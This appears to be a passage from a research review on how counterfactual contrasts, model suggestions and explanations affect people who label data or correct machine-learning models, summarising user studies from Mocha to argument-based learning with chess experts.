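Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, tested this way of writing sentences without human annotators. They used three filters to discard sentences that were badly formed, no longer matched the rule, or did not get the intended label from GPT-4o. Between 81% and 94% of the generated sentences kept the rule, depending on the data set. It is less clear how often the label changed. For Yelp reviews, the paper reports that 98% of the sentences took on the new label but only 45% lost the old one, which is impossible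 if each sentence has one label. Either GPT-4o could assign several labels, or the 98% covers only sentences that had already lost the old label, in which case more than half of the sentences failed.

In the same paper, classifiers trained on both stored and generated sentences did up to twice as well with fewer than 70 annotations as those trained only on stored sentences, which a program had picked at random or by various selection methods. The advantage shrank as annotations accumulated. However, the annotation count seems to include only the stored sentences. The generated ones were added with labels from GPT-4o, so the classifier had more examples for the same amount of simulated work, but in Mocha a person has to check each generated sentence.

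### Two theories of how people compare things

Mocha's design draws on two theories of human learning. According to one of them, variation theory, people learn a concept by seeing one aspect vary while the others stay the same. Pupils who see triangles in different orientations can work out that a triangle needs three sides but can point in any direction. Mocha applies this by keeping the part of a sentence that matches the rule and varying the rest.

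Gebreegziabher and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between. The system asks the user about grilled cheese, which the definition excludes but the language model labels a sandwich. If the user agrees with the label, "meat" becomes "any filling", and the next question can test another part of the definition, such as the number of slices.

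Unlike the grilled cheese in the analogy, which shows that a definition is too narrow, Mocha's sentences always match the rule, so they can only show that it is too broad. They can help with a rule that is too narrow only indirectly, by supplying a new example for a different label.

According to structural alignment theory, people compare two things by first matching up their parts and then noticing how the matched parts differ. A plane and a car both have engines, so a difference in engine size stands out. Wings are harder to compare because a car has no counterpart to them, even though they may matter more to what makes something a plane. Mocha's screen makes the matching easier by using grey for the words that a rewritten sentence shares with the original and black for the new words. It also colours the words that match the faulty rule, so the user can see why the model would get the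 sentence wrong.

### The study with 18 participants

Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited 18 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. Nine labelled Yelp reviews, and nine labelled the emotions in passages from tales. Neither task required expert knowledge. Each person worked for 25 minutes with each of three versions of the tool, in varying order.

| Counterexamples written to match the model's rules | Changes marked | Average number of items annotated |
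|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70.8 |
| Yes | No | 69.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 84.6 |

With the changes marked, participants annotated about 20% more items and finished each batch faster than with either of the other versions. The first sentence in a batch took about the same time in all three versions, so the time saved came from the later sentences. The two unmarked versions did not differ significantly, which suggests that the marking made people faster, rather than the rules. The reported significance for batch times (p < 0.0001) is probably too strong, because the test treats all measurements as independent although they come from the same 18 people.

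Participants thought aloud as they worked, and with the marked version they generally skipped the grey words. This explains the speed, but it can lead to mistakes. If the original says "not friendly" and the copy says "not cheap", a reader who skips the grey "not" will misunderstand the copy. The study could not detect such mistakes because participants decided for themselves what the labels meant, so there were no correct answers to check against.

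Participants felt that they learned more about the data and had more control over the model with the marked version. Although they worked faster with it, they did not find it significantly easier to use, and their scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between versions.

To measure how the counterexamples affected the model, Gebreegziabher and colleagues trained it once on the original sentences each participant had labelled and once on these plus the labelled counterexamples. They scored both versions by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. With the counterexamples, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.72. Scores improved for 16 of the 18 participants, and the individual changes ranged from −0.14 to +0.40. The two participants whose scores fell had started with the best models. F1 combines precision (how many of the labels the model assigns are correct) and recall (how many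 of the correct labels it finds). Precision rose by 0.24 on average and recall by 0.17. This fits the fact that the counterexamples mainly expose rules that are too broad.

In one participant's case, the program had learned that "sister" indicates fear, a rule that gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. The participant labelled counterexamples that mentioned a sister but expressed other emotions, and the program eventually switched to rules with words such as "frighten".

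Neither result is a clean comparison with plain labelling. All three versions of the tool showed counterexamples, so the study did not measure how fast participants would have labelled ordinary sentences. The models trained with counterexamples also had more labels, and the same number of extra ordinary sentences might have helped as much. The models were judged against the participants' own final labels, and it is unclear from the paper whether they had already trained on those labels.

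### Marking what differs

Marking can also slow people down. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *DxHF*, a screen for people who compare two answers from a language model and choose the more helpful one. Developers use these choices to train reward models, which score such answers. DxHF splits both answers into short claims, draws links between similar claims and shows the less relevant ones in lighter grey. The full answers stay on the screen.

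In a test of DxHF with 160 paid online workers, 66.3% of choices matched the preference recorded in an existing data set, compared with 61.6% on an ordinary screen. Each choice took 18 seconds longer on average. Mocha and DxHF probably differ in speed because of how much people have to read. Mocha's users have just read the original and can skip most of each copy, while DxHF adds a list of claims to two texts that people may still want to read in full. One participant warned that someone reading the separate claims could miss the overall impression.

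Shi and colleagues then asked 36 other people to use versions with one feature removed. Choices matched the recorded preference in 66.7% of cases with the full screen, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the grey shading. With nine comparisons per person, these differences are too small to show which feature matters. Mocha greys words that are unchanged from the original, which a program can determine exactly by counting added and deleted words, whereas DxHF greys claims that a model classifies as irrelevant to the question, and that classification may be wrong. Shi and colleagues also left out questions that required specialist knowledge, so their results are only weak evidence of how a physician would do with a screen like this.

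People can also misread the highlighting. *EUCA* (2021) describes interviews in which participants saw two cases with different predictions and the differences between them highlighted. Some confused this with another common display, which highlights the features that most influenced a single prediction. An annotator who makes this mistake might reject a highlighted feature as unimportant when the highlight only indicates that changing the feature would change the prediction. In a bird recognition task, one participant expected the pair to make them "remember the wrong thing" because the two birds looked so similar.

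### Stored or generated, one or several

No user study seems to have compared stored contrasts with generated ones on the same task. The simulated comparison of Mocha's sentences with stored ones measured their value for training, not how easily people understand them. Mocha greys out the words that a rewritten sentence shares with the original, which works well because the two share most of their words. A stored sentence would usually share few, so there would be little to grey out. Participants made a similar point about the version whose counterexamples did not follow the rules. One felt that the sentences were independent of the original, and another that they were completely new. A stored contrast might therefore take longer to read, but it cannot have the odd phrasing or visual flaws of generated material.

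The evidence on how many contrasts to show is better, although it doesn't come from annotators. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* reports a laboratory study with 112 people who knew little about finance or machine learning. They read about a loan applicant whom a model had rejected, along with changes that would have reversed the decision, such as a shorter loan. Those who saw several such examples correctly answered 5.1 of seven questions about the explanation on average, compared with 4.2 for those who saw only one. Adding features for comparing the examples did not improve the scores. A single example may make people think there is only one way to change the decision, so an annotator who sees only one could reject one spurious feature and overlook a second.

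A screen can also repeat the same difference across several cases. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) found that this helped users learn about the subject or the system. The fast image generator DiDAE uses the same idea, showing the teacher a page of before-and-after pairs that needs only one decision. In both user studies, however, people only had to understand a model. Neither study measured whether they would have corrected it better, or whether the improvement was worth the extra reading time.

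### When the annotator can see the model's label

Most of these screens show the annotator a label suggested by the model or a language model. This can cause anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first answer they see. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with 410 paid online workers, who assigned themes to quotations from community discussions about topics such as vaccination. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by a language model, either in a list below the text or already highlighted among the answer options.

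A majority of the five people who labelled each quotation chose 40% of the labels proposed by the language model GPT-4 when they could not see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could. All five agreed with the proposal in 8% of cases without suggestions and in 38% when it was already highlighted, the strongest effect of any version. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster, although they also had to spend time rating the suggestions' quality.

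Anchoring also makes the model look better than it is. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 when judged against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The same problem could affect feedback accuracy, the measure that Bender and colleagues proposed for the follicle classifier. If a tired teacher becomes more willing to accept altered images, the score rises even though the model has not improved.

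The themes were subjective, so the study does not show how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts may resist suggestions better and that showing alternatives may weaken the effect, but they tested neither. A contrast is one way to show an alternative, but the Mocha study could not test whether it weakens the effect because all three versions displayed a proposed label next to each counterexample. It is still unknown whether a label with a contrast anchors annotators less than a label alone does.

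### Explanations and what the annotator already knows

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, separated the effect of seeing the model's answer from that of seeing its reasons. Their 36 participants, all paid online workers, used facts such as age, education and occupation to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the case, twelve saw the case and the model's answer, and twelve saw both plus a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the answer. The chart explained a single prediction and did not show a contrast.

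Each person labelled 20 cases for a model at the start of its training and 20 for one that had already learned from about 200. The next case was always the one on which the model was least certain, and the model retrained after every label. The table gives percentages, except for the last column, which gives the early model's gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| What the annotator saw | Agreed with the early model | Agreed with the late model | Correct labels, early | Correct labels, late | Early model's gain |
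|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case only | 55.0 | 47.9 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 13.7 |
| Case and answer | 58.3 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 11.7 |
| Case, answer and explanation | 62.9 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 55.0 | 11.8 |

The models improved by about the same amount with all three screens. The late model hardly improved, and people found its questions harder because only the difficult cases were left.

The effect of explanations depended on how much participants knew about the task, which the averages don't show. Ghai and colleagues measured this knowledge with 20 practice cases. Compared with seeing only the model's answer, seeing explanations made high scorers more accurate at labeling and low scorers less accurate, although the researchers had expected explanations to help the people who knew least. The low scorers more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. They apparently took the chart as evidence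 for the answer, while people who knew more could see that the reasons were poor. This is encouraging for work with domain experts, but splitting twelve people by knowledge leaves only a handful in each group, and none of the twelve was a professional.

Explanations also increased the perceived workload, but only for participants with some experience of AI, perhaps because they examined the charts more closely. Participants who do not enjoy demanding mental work were less satisfied when they were given explanations. However, explanations helped participants judge when a model was ready for use. On a five-point scale, trust in the early model averaged 2.4 among participants who saw explanations and 3.1 among those who saw only the cases. Both groups rated their trust in the late model at about 3.

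The experiment probably understates what explanations can contribute, because Ghai and colleagues trained the models only on the labels and not on participants' comments. Participants who saw explanations could comment on them, and 142 of their 258 comments were specific enough to use. In most of these, the participant wanted a feature to count more or less. One, for example, complained that the model gave too much weight to being married. Participants who saw only the model's answer mostly wrote about the person's job, so the explanations drew attention to features that participants would otherwise have ignored.

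### Before or after the annotator's own judgement

Ghai and colleagues suggest that annotators could judge a case before they see the explanation. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested a similar arrangement with 19 practising veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's predictions with the image. The other group recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the predictions and could change their answers.

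The radiologists who gave their answers before seeing the AI's predictions agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers afterwards, found the AI less useful and took about as long as the other group. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Professional knowledge therefore did not prevent anchoring in the group that saw the predictions immediately, although the effect was minimal for life-threatening findings.

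Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction led to worse diagnoses, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists and they ignored much of its advice. But seeing the predictions immediately improved diagnoses only slightly, because people also copied the AI's mistakes. Independent judgements matter more when the purpose is to correct a model, because a label that repeats the model's error confirms that error.

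In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators label texts in several languages before they see the language model's answers, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. The model found some cases that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. The paper does not compare this procedure with showing the answers first.

CINCER likewise shows its stored counterexample only after the annotator has given a label. Its simulated annotator always corrected a wrong label, whereas the radiologists seldom changed theirs. But the radiologists saw only a prediction and a confidence score, and a conflicting case might be more persuasive. In the Mocha study, some participants changed their original label after reading the counterexamples. One added the label "products" to a sentence about service, reasoning that a doctor's practice sells service as its product.

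Participants also often used the original sentence and its label to decide how to label the copies. One labelled a copy both "sad" and "fearful" because the original had suggested a frightening story, and said that "sad" alone would have seemed right without this context. A contrast can therefore anchor an annotator even if the screen hides the model's label. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is, or whether experts give better feedback when they see the contrast before or after making their own judgement.

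## Experiments on whether contrasts help people find a model's error

Annotators have to work out what a model got wrong before they can correct it. If a toxicologist blames the colour of the stain when the classifier relies on size, her feedback removes a harmless feature and leaves the problem in place. Several experiments have tested whether contrasts help people make this diagnosis. The most direct one concerns robots, whose owners can easily see that something went wrong but often cannot tell why.

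### The robot and the glass mug

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a household robot whose manufacturer trained it on ceramic and metal mugs. Its owner asks it to fetch a glass mug, and it crashes into the coffee table. The owner cannot tell whether the cause was the glass, the table or the place where the mug stood. The method that Peng and colleagues propose works as follows:

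1. The owner demonstrates the task once in the scene where the robot failed.
2. A program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the owner did.
3. The owner watches the failed attempt and the successful one in the altered scene, and decides whether the difference between the scenes should matter for the task.
4. If it should not, the program copies the demonstration with other versions of that feature and retrains the robot on the copies.

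The search in the second step solves

$$\arg\min_{\Delta\phi} \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\left[\Phi(s'_0)_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\right] \quad \text{such that} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Here $\Phi$ turns a scene into a list of features, such as the colour (property $j$) of the mug (object $i$). The original scene is $s'_0$, and $s_0^{\text{cf}}$ is the scene after the edit $\Delta\phi$. The sum counts the features that differ between the two scenes. The condition requires the robot's action in the edited scene, $a_t^{\text{cf}}$, to stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the owner's action, $a_t^h$, at every time step $t$.

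Suppose the program describes the scene by the mug's material, the mug's colour and the table's colour. If it changes the table from brown to white, the robot still crashes. If it changes the mug from glass to ceramic, the robot picks up the mug with nearly the same movements as the owner. Making both changes also works but takes two edits instead of one, so the program changes only the mug's material.

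This shows what the robot reacted to but not whether it should have. If the owner wants the robot to treat all mugs alike, the material is irrelevant, and the program copies the demonstration with mugs of every material it knows, keeping the owner's movements the same. CAIPI makes its counterexamples in the same way, but keeps the label the same instead of the movements. But if the owner thinks of the glass object as a cup and doesn't want it when asking for a mug, the material matters, and the program makes no copies.

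The method works only if the list of features includes the cause and if software can redraw the scene convincingly. The search can also become very slow. With two objects that can each have 29 shapes and 81 colours, there are 216 ways to change one feature but about five million ways to change all four. Peng and colleagues tried every possibility and acknowledge that this may not be practical outside a simulation.

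### What 20 people could diagnose

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, in which an agent moves towards a coloured goal, an agent needs a key to get through a door, and a robot arm places objects on a table. The 20 participants were between 18 and 35 years old, and only a tenth had worked with machine learning. Each received 12 tasks in which the agent failed. They had to identify the cause, either from the failed attempt alone or with the help of a counterfactual, and decide whether that cause should matter for the task.

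The study produced 240 responses. Participants identified the cause more accurately with counterfactuals in all three environments (p < .001 in each). The improvement was largest in the robot arm environment, which had by far the most shapes and colours to choose from.

It is unclear whether the same people saw both versions. Peng and colleagues call the experiment between-subject, which means that different people see each version, but their description suggests that for every task they showed the failure and asked for the cause, then showed the counterfactual and asked again. The number of responses does not settle this, because 20 people with 12 tasks each would give 240 responses if they answered each task once and 480 if they answered twice, but also 240 if each pair of answers counted as one response. If the same people answered twice, some of the improvement may come from having a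 second look. The significance test also treats all responses as independent, although each person gave at least 12.

A more basic limitation is that the counterfactual nearly reveals the answer. The program finds the feature that changes the robot's behaviour before the participant sees anything, and the edited scene differs from the original only in that feature. The result shows that people can read such a contrast, but the program did most of the diagnosis. It also used ideal demonstrations, which came from an oracle instead of the participants. A real owner's movements would be less precise, and the program might then find no matching edit or the wrong one.

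Only a person can decide whether the feature should matter. When it did matter, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. For instance, if the task was to go to the blue object, they recognised that going to a red one would be wrong. They answered significantly differently when the same kind of feature was irrelevant, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Still, when the feature mattered, they were wrong about a fifth of the time, and each mistake would teach the robot to ignore something important. The researchers also wrote the goals, so participants only had to apply an instruction. People who have to work out their own preferences may find the question harder.

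To measure the effect on the robot, Peng and colleagues varied the correct feature as often as participants had identified it and a random feature the rest of the time, rather than retraining the robot on each participant's answers. The agents learned more efficiently at the success rate participants achieved with counterfactuals than at the rate without them. This confirms that a better diagnosis leads to better training data, but the method does not measure harm from systematic mistakes, such as many people blaming the same wrong feature.

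A pilot study with five participants illustrates why people need help. Without counterfactuals, none of the five could list the features relevant to a task better than chance. Two included too many because they did not know what might affect the robot. The other three left some out because they could not imagine how the scene might change. For example, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they named the colour of the target but not its shape, because they had not considered that the target could be anything but a pan.

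### Learning a model's rule in the Alien Zoo

The robot study tested whether people could recognise a cause that a program had already isolated. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, designed an online game to study whether people can work out a model's rule from a series of counterfactuals. Players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model calculates from each meal how much the pack grows or shrinks, and the players have to find out which plants matter. In the harder version, the pack grows with the amount of one plant, but only if the meal also contains one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third.

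The game lasts 12 rounds. After every second round, the screen shows the player's last two meals. Some players also see a counterfactual for each meal, which is a similar meal that would have had a better result. The players were paid online workers, and the subject was abstract so that none of them had relevant knowledge.

Two other experiments compared kinds of counterfactual in the same game. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), one group saw the closest meal with a better result, while the other saw only meals from the model's training data. In *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023), players saw meals that would have been better, meals that would have been worse, one of each, or none. The table shows how well the players did and how they rated the feedback.

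| Comparison | Players in the analysis | Size of the pack | Ratings of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals or none, three plants matter | 39 | Larger with counterfactuals from round 9 | More helpful with counterfactuals (3.7 against 1.8 out of 5) |
| Counterfactuals or none, two plants matter | 43 | Larger with counterfactuals from round 5 | More helpful with counterfactuals (4.7 against 3.7) |
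| Closest meals or meals from the training data | 74 | Larger with the closest meals in rounds 11 and 12 | No significant difference |
| Better meals, worse meals, both or none | 158 | Largest with better meals; no significant difference between worse meals and none | No significant difference |

When three plants mattered, every player without counterfactuals went from 20 aliens to the minimum of two. Counterfactuals clearly helped, but players could also grow their pack by copying the suggested meal without understanding why it was better. This may explain why seeing meals with worse results helped so little. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that better meals work well because they match the player's goal. Copying would produce the same pattern, and the group that saw one of each would get middling results because it had only half as many good meals to copy.

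The players' answers about which plants mattered are a better test of understanding than pack size, and the benefit was smaller on this measure. In the harder version, players with counterfactuals classified 3.0 of the five plants correctly as relevant or irrelevant, compared with 1.9 for those without. Guessing would give 2.5. In the easier version, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, which did not differ significantly, but all players with counterfactuals recognised the most important plant, compared with 57% of the others. Players who saw the closest meals ended with larger packs than those who saw meals from the training data, but they were no better at naming the relevant plants. An annotator who has to tell developers which feature is spurious needs this explicit knowledge, which a larger pack does not prove.

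Kuhl and colleagues had expected players to learn more from realistic examples, so the advantage of the closest meals surprised them. Their experiment is the nearest thing to a comparison of generated contrasts with stored ones, because the realistic meals all came from existing data. But the realistic meals also differed more from what the player had chosen, so players had more trouble seeing which change had made the difference. Domain experts might react differently from the players, who had no idea what aliens normally eat. A pathologist would notice an impossible follicle and might dismiss it.

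In all of these experiments, the model defined the right answer, so participants had no error to find. The experiments show that lay people can learn something about a model's rule from counterfactuals, but an annotator must also notice when the rule is wrong. Even learning the rule is not assured. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) cite earlier studies in which counterfactuals did not improve performance. In this paper, the journal version of *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, they suggest that their own players may have learned more because they could try out each insight in the next round.

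In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 participants choose exercises for other people with the help of an AI system. Some saw an ordinary explanation, which listed all the reasons for the AI's recommendation. Others saw only how the recommendation differed from the choice that a second model expected a person to make. This second group became better at making decisions without the AI, which copying its recommendations cannot explain. Participants seemed to learn less when the explanation compared the recommendation with a random alternative, although this difference was only marginally significant. A contrast may therefore be most useful when it addresses what the annotator was likely to think anyway, but these participants were learning from the AI rather than correcting it.

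### Arguments for both answers

For language models, researchers have tested a looser kind of contrast, in which the model gives arguments both for and against an answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 paid online workers to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were false. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. The one-sided explanation gave ChatGPT's verdict and its reasons. The two-sided explanation showed arguments for and against the claim side by side, without a verdict.

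ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements, separately for claims where the one-sided explanation was right and claims where it was wrong. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the other columns and may be off by a point or two.

| What participants saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59 | 61 | 49 |
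| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 73 | 79 | 54 |
| One-sided explanation | 74 | 87 | 35 |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69 | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | about 77 | 87 | 43 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read a one-sided explanation did worse than those who saw only the claim. Two-sided explanations prevented this, but made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. People did no better with two-sided explanations than with the passages, which took about two and a half minutes per claim to read, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

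An explanation that helps people find more of a model's errors can still make their feedback less accurate if it also leads them to reject more correct answers. Out of 100 claims, ChatGPT would get 22 wrong. People with one-sided explanations would correct about 8 of these errors but also overturn about 10 correct verdicts. With two-sided explanations, they would correct about 12 errors and overturn about 21 correct verdicts. If developers replaced ChatGPT's verdicts with these judgements, the number of wrong labels would rise from 22 to about 24 with one-sided explanations and about 31 with two-sided ones.

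If the percentages in the table held at any level of model accuracy, two-sided explanations would lead to more accurate judgements overall only when the model was right less than 60% of the time. Accuracy that low may be rare across all cases, but active learning selects the cases the model is uncertain about, where its accuracy can be that low.

The experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from the second argument, because the two-sided version also hid ChatGPT's verdict. People may have followed ChatGPT less often simply because they did not know its verdict. The arguments also did not explain why a claim was true rather than false, since ChatGPT wrote each one separately. A text that addressed the point on which the two sides disagreed might have been easier to judge.

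Si and colleagues also asked participants how they had decided. With two-sided explanations, participants mentioned which argument was stronger in 42% of their answers, and that both arguments led to the same conclusion in 27%. For example, ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, argued that Neptune does not have more than 13 moons because it has 14. Such mistakes make the wrong side easy to recognise. Current models probably make fewer of them, so people may now find it harder to tell which side is wrong. GPT-3.5 could already be persuasive when it invented facts. To support a false claim about a baseball manager, it placed him third in the all-time ranking when he was actually fifth.

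### Later experiments with model-written arguments

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided arguments with 192 people. Each participant answered four difficult questions, one each about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually right, and it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants first gave their own answer. Half then read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and everyone discussed the question with the model before giving a final answer.

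Participants who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the groups was not significant. As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the arguments made people less likely to adopt the model's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong. But their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well, which matters if developers give more weight to feedback from confident annotators.

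Recchia and colleagues also examined the 72 conversations after which a participant answered correctly although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so the participant did not have to find the error. In 40 others, participants found the error by asking for information that the prepared arguments did not contain. They got the model to contradict itself, combined what they had learned from several questions, or both.

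Other recent studies suggest that explanations help most when people can check them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers that a model had taken from a document. They missed more errors when shown the model's explanations than when shown relevant passages from the document, although both saved time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance on the AI's predictions without making decisions more accurate.

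*Show me the evidence* (2026), however, found that explanations did not make people more likely to accept an AI system's wrong verdicts. It tested 208 paid online workers who checked claims with the system's help and could look at the evidence behind its verdicts. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, participants often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

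The most favourable result comes from questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of the questions correctly with a language model's explanations but only 48.5% with its answers alone. The model itself was right 60% of the time. People given explanations also overruled 47.5% of its wrong answers, more than any other group. The same kind of help may have been much more useful here than for the claims about Neptune, which required outside knowledge, because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning.

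If so, the benefit for experts should depend on what they can check for themselves. A pathologist can count the cell layers in an altered follicle without trusting anyone's account. But a patient's record may contain nothing a physician could use to check a model's argument that the disease will progress quickly, and adding an argument for the opposite view would not change that.

Arguments from a language model can sway people even on familiar subjects. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of various answers to everyday common-sense questions, which they could have judged from their own experience. Arguments written by language models still shifted their ratings up or down.

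### What people prefer and what helps them

Researchers often ask users which explanations they like, partly because this is much easier than measuring how well users judge a model. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations for automated homes and offices. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six scenes in which a device did something unexpected. For a locked meeting room, the causal explanation was that it was before 8:30 a.m., and the counterfactual was that the door would be open if it were 8:30 or later. Participants ranked the two explanations and no explanation, and later rated both kinds of explanation for wording and content.

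Participants did not clearly favour either kind of explanation. They preferred the wording of the causal explanations, with an average rating of 4.24 against 2.94 for the counterfactuals. The low rating may have more to do with the fixed template that produced the sentences than with counterfactuals in general. For content, the counterfactuals were slightly ahead, with 3.65 against 3.53, but among 17 people this is a difference of only two rating points in total. Participants tended to choose causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing.

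Trapp and colleagues did not test participants' judgement. They told participants that every explanation was correct and didn't ask them to predict what a device would do or find a faulty rule. An expert might prefer a short causal explanation when busy but find more errors with a contrast that takes longer to read, or the reverse.

People's ratings of explanations did not reliably match how much the explanations improved their performance in studies that measured both. In the Alien Zoo, players rated counterfactuals about equally whether they showed better or worse meals, although only those showing better meals helped much. Kuhl and colleagues describe an experiment by Warren and others on an AI system that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Participants found counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, but the counterfactuals gave them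 only a small advantage in predicting the system's decisions. For the LSAT questions, however, the explanations with the highest ratings also led to the most accurate answers.

Ratings still matter, because experts may stop using a system they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or learning between people who saw a contrast before deciding and people who had to decide first. But those who had to decide first felt less competent and less in control. If developers ask for an expert's independent judgement before showing a contrast, the expert may therefore enjoy the work less.

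## Case studies with physicians and other experts

Practising experts have given feedback by comparing examples in two ways. In argument-based machine learning, an expert explains individual cases and compares them with conflicting ones, and a program learns new rules from these explanations. In audits of medical classifiers, physicians compare generated images and describe what makes the classifier change its prediction. These audits can uncover spurious features, but they don't change the classifier.

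### Argument-based machine learning

Martin Možina, Jure Žabkar and Ivan Bratko introduced argument-based machine learning in 2007. In this method, an argument is a reason why a particular case belongs to its class. Možina (2018) points out in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* that a physician would find it very hard to write general rules for diagnosing pneumonia but can easily explain why one patient has it. The physician might cite the patient's high temperature, but fever may be typical of only some kinds of pneumonia or some groups of patients. The program therefore has to use high temperature when it explains this patient's diagnosis, but it can explain other diagnoses differently.

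The program ABCN2 extends an older method that learns if-then rules from labelled cases. For each case that comes with an expert's argument, it must find at least one rule that covers the case and includes the expert's reason among its conditions. The expert can say that a value is high or low, and the program finds the cut-off in the data. This removes one difficulty with answers such as "A is much larger in X than in Y".

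Experts don't have time to explain every case, so a procedure called the refinement loop selects the cases for them:

1. The program learns rules from the labelled cases and any arguments it already has.
2. It looks for the critical example, which is the case that its rules predict worst. To find it, the program repeatedly sets aside part of the data, learns rules from the rest and tests them on the part it set aside.
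3. The expert explains why the critical example has its class. A knowledge engineer, who mediates between the expert and the program, expresses the reason in terms of the attributes recorded for each case. If no attribute fits, the engineer programs a new one.
4. The program learns new rules with this argument and searches the stored cases for a counterexample.
5. If it finds one, the expert explains why the two cases belong to different classes, the engineer adds the answer to the argument, and the program repeats the search. Otherwise the loop starts again with a new critical example.

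A counterexample must belong to a different class from the critical example, the new rules must apply the expert's reason to it, and the program must predict it less well than before it received the expert's argument. The expert's reason is therefore true of the counterexample but leads to the wrong class, which exposes a gap in the expert's reasoning. For Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, the stored case was the model's reason for a wrong prediction.

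### An exchange about a chess bishop

In *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008) used the loop to teach a chess tutoring program what a bad bishop is. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, and its own side's pawns get in its way if they stand on that colour. Chess players broadly agree on what makes a bishop bad, but even experts find it hard to define.

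The data consisted of 200 positions from real games in which Black had one bishop. Two experts, a woman grandmaster and a FIDE master, rated 78 of these bishops as bad. The program described each position with about 100 attributes from the chess program Crafty. The researchers trained it on 100 positions and tested it on the other 100. Its first rules were right in 72% of the test positions, only 11 percentage points better than calling every bishop "not bad".

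The first critical example was a bishop that the experts had rated as not bad, although the rules did not classify it that way. When asked why, the experts said that the pawns did not seriously restrict its mobility. Crafty's existing mobility attribute treated every piece in the bishop's path as an obstacle. In this position, as Možina later explained, the obstacle was a knight that could easily move away. The researchers programmed a new attribute that counts the squares a bishop can reach if only pawns block it, and added the argument that this number is high.

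The program then found a counterexample, a bishop that also had high mobility by the new measure but that the experts had rated as bad. When the experts compared the two positions, they noticed that the second had more pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, some of them in the centre. The researchers turned this into another attribute, which weights each of these "bad pawns" according to its square. The argument now required high mobility and a low weight of bad pawns, and the program found no further counterexamples. It learned that a bishop is not bad if it can reach at least four squares and the weight of the bad pawns is at most 32. This rule covered 39 of the 61 training positions in which the bishop was not bad, and none in which it was.

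The experts chose the attributes and the direction of each condition, and the program set the thresholds at 4 and 32. The program could not easily have chosen the attributes, because it had none that measured how pawns restrict a bishop, and the experts had no reason to think of 32 as a limit.

### What the counterexamples added

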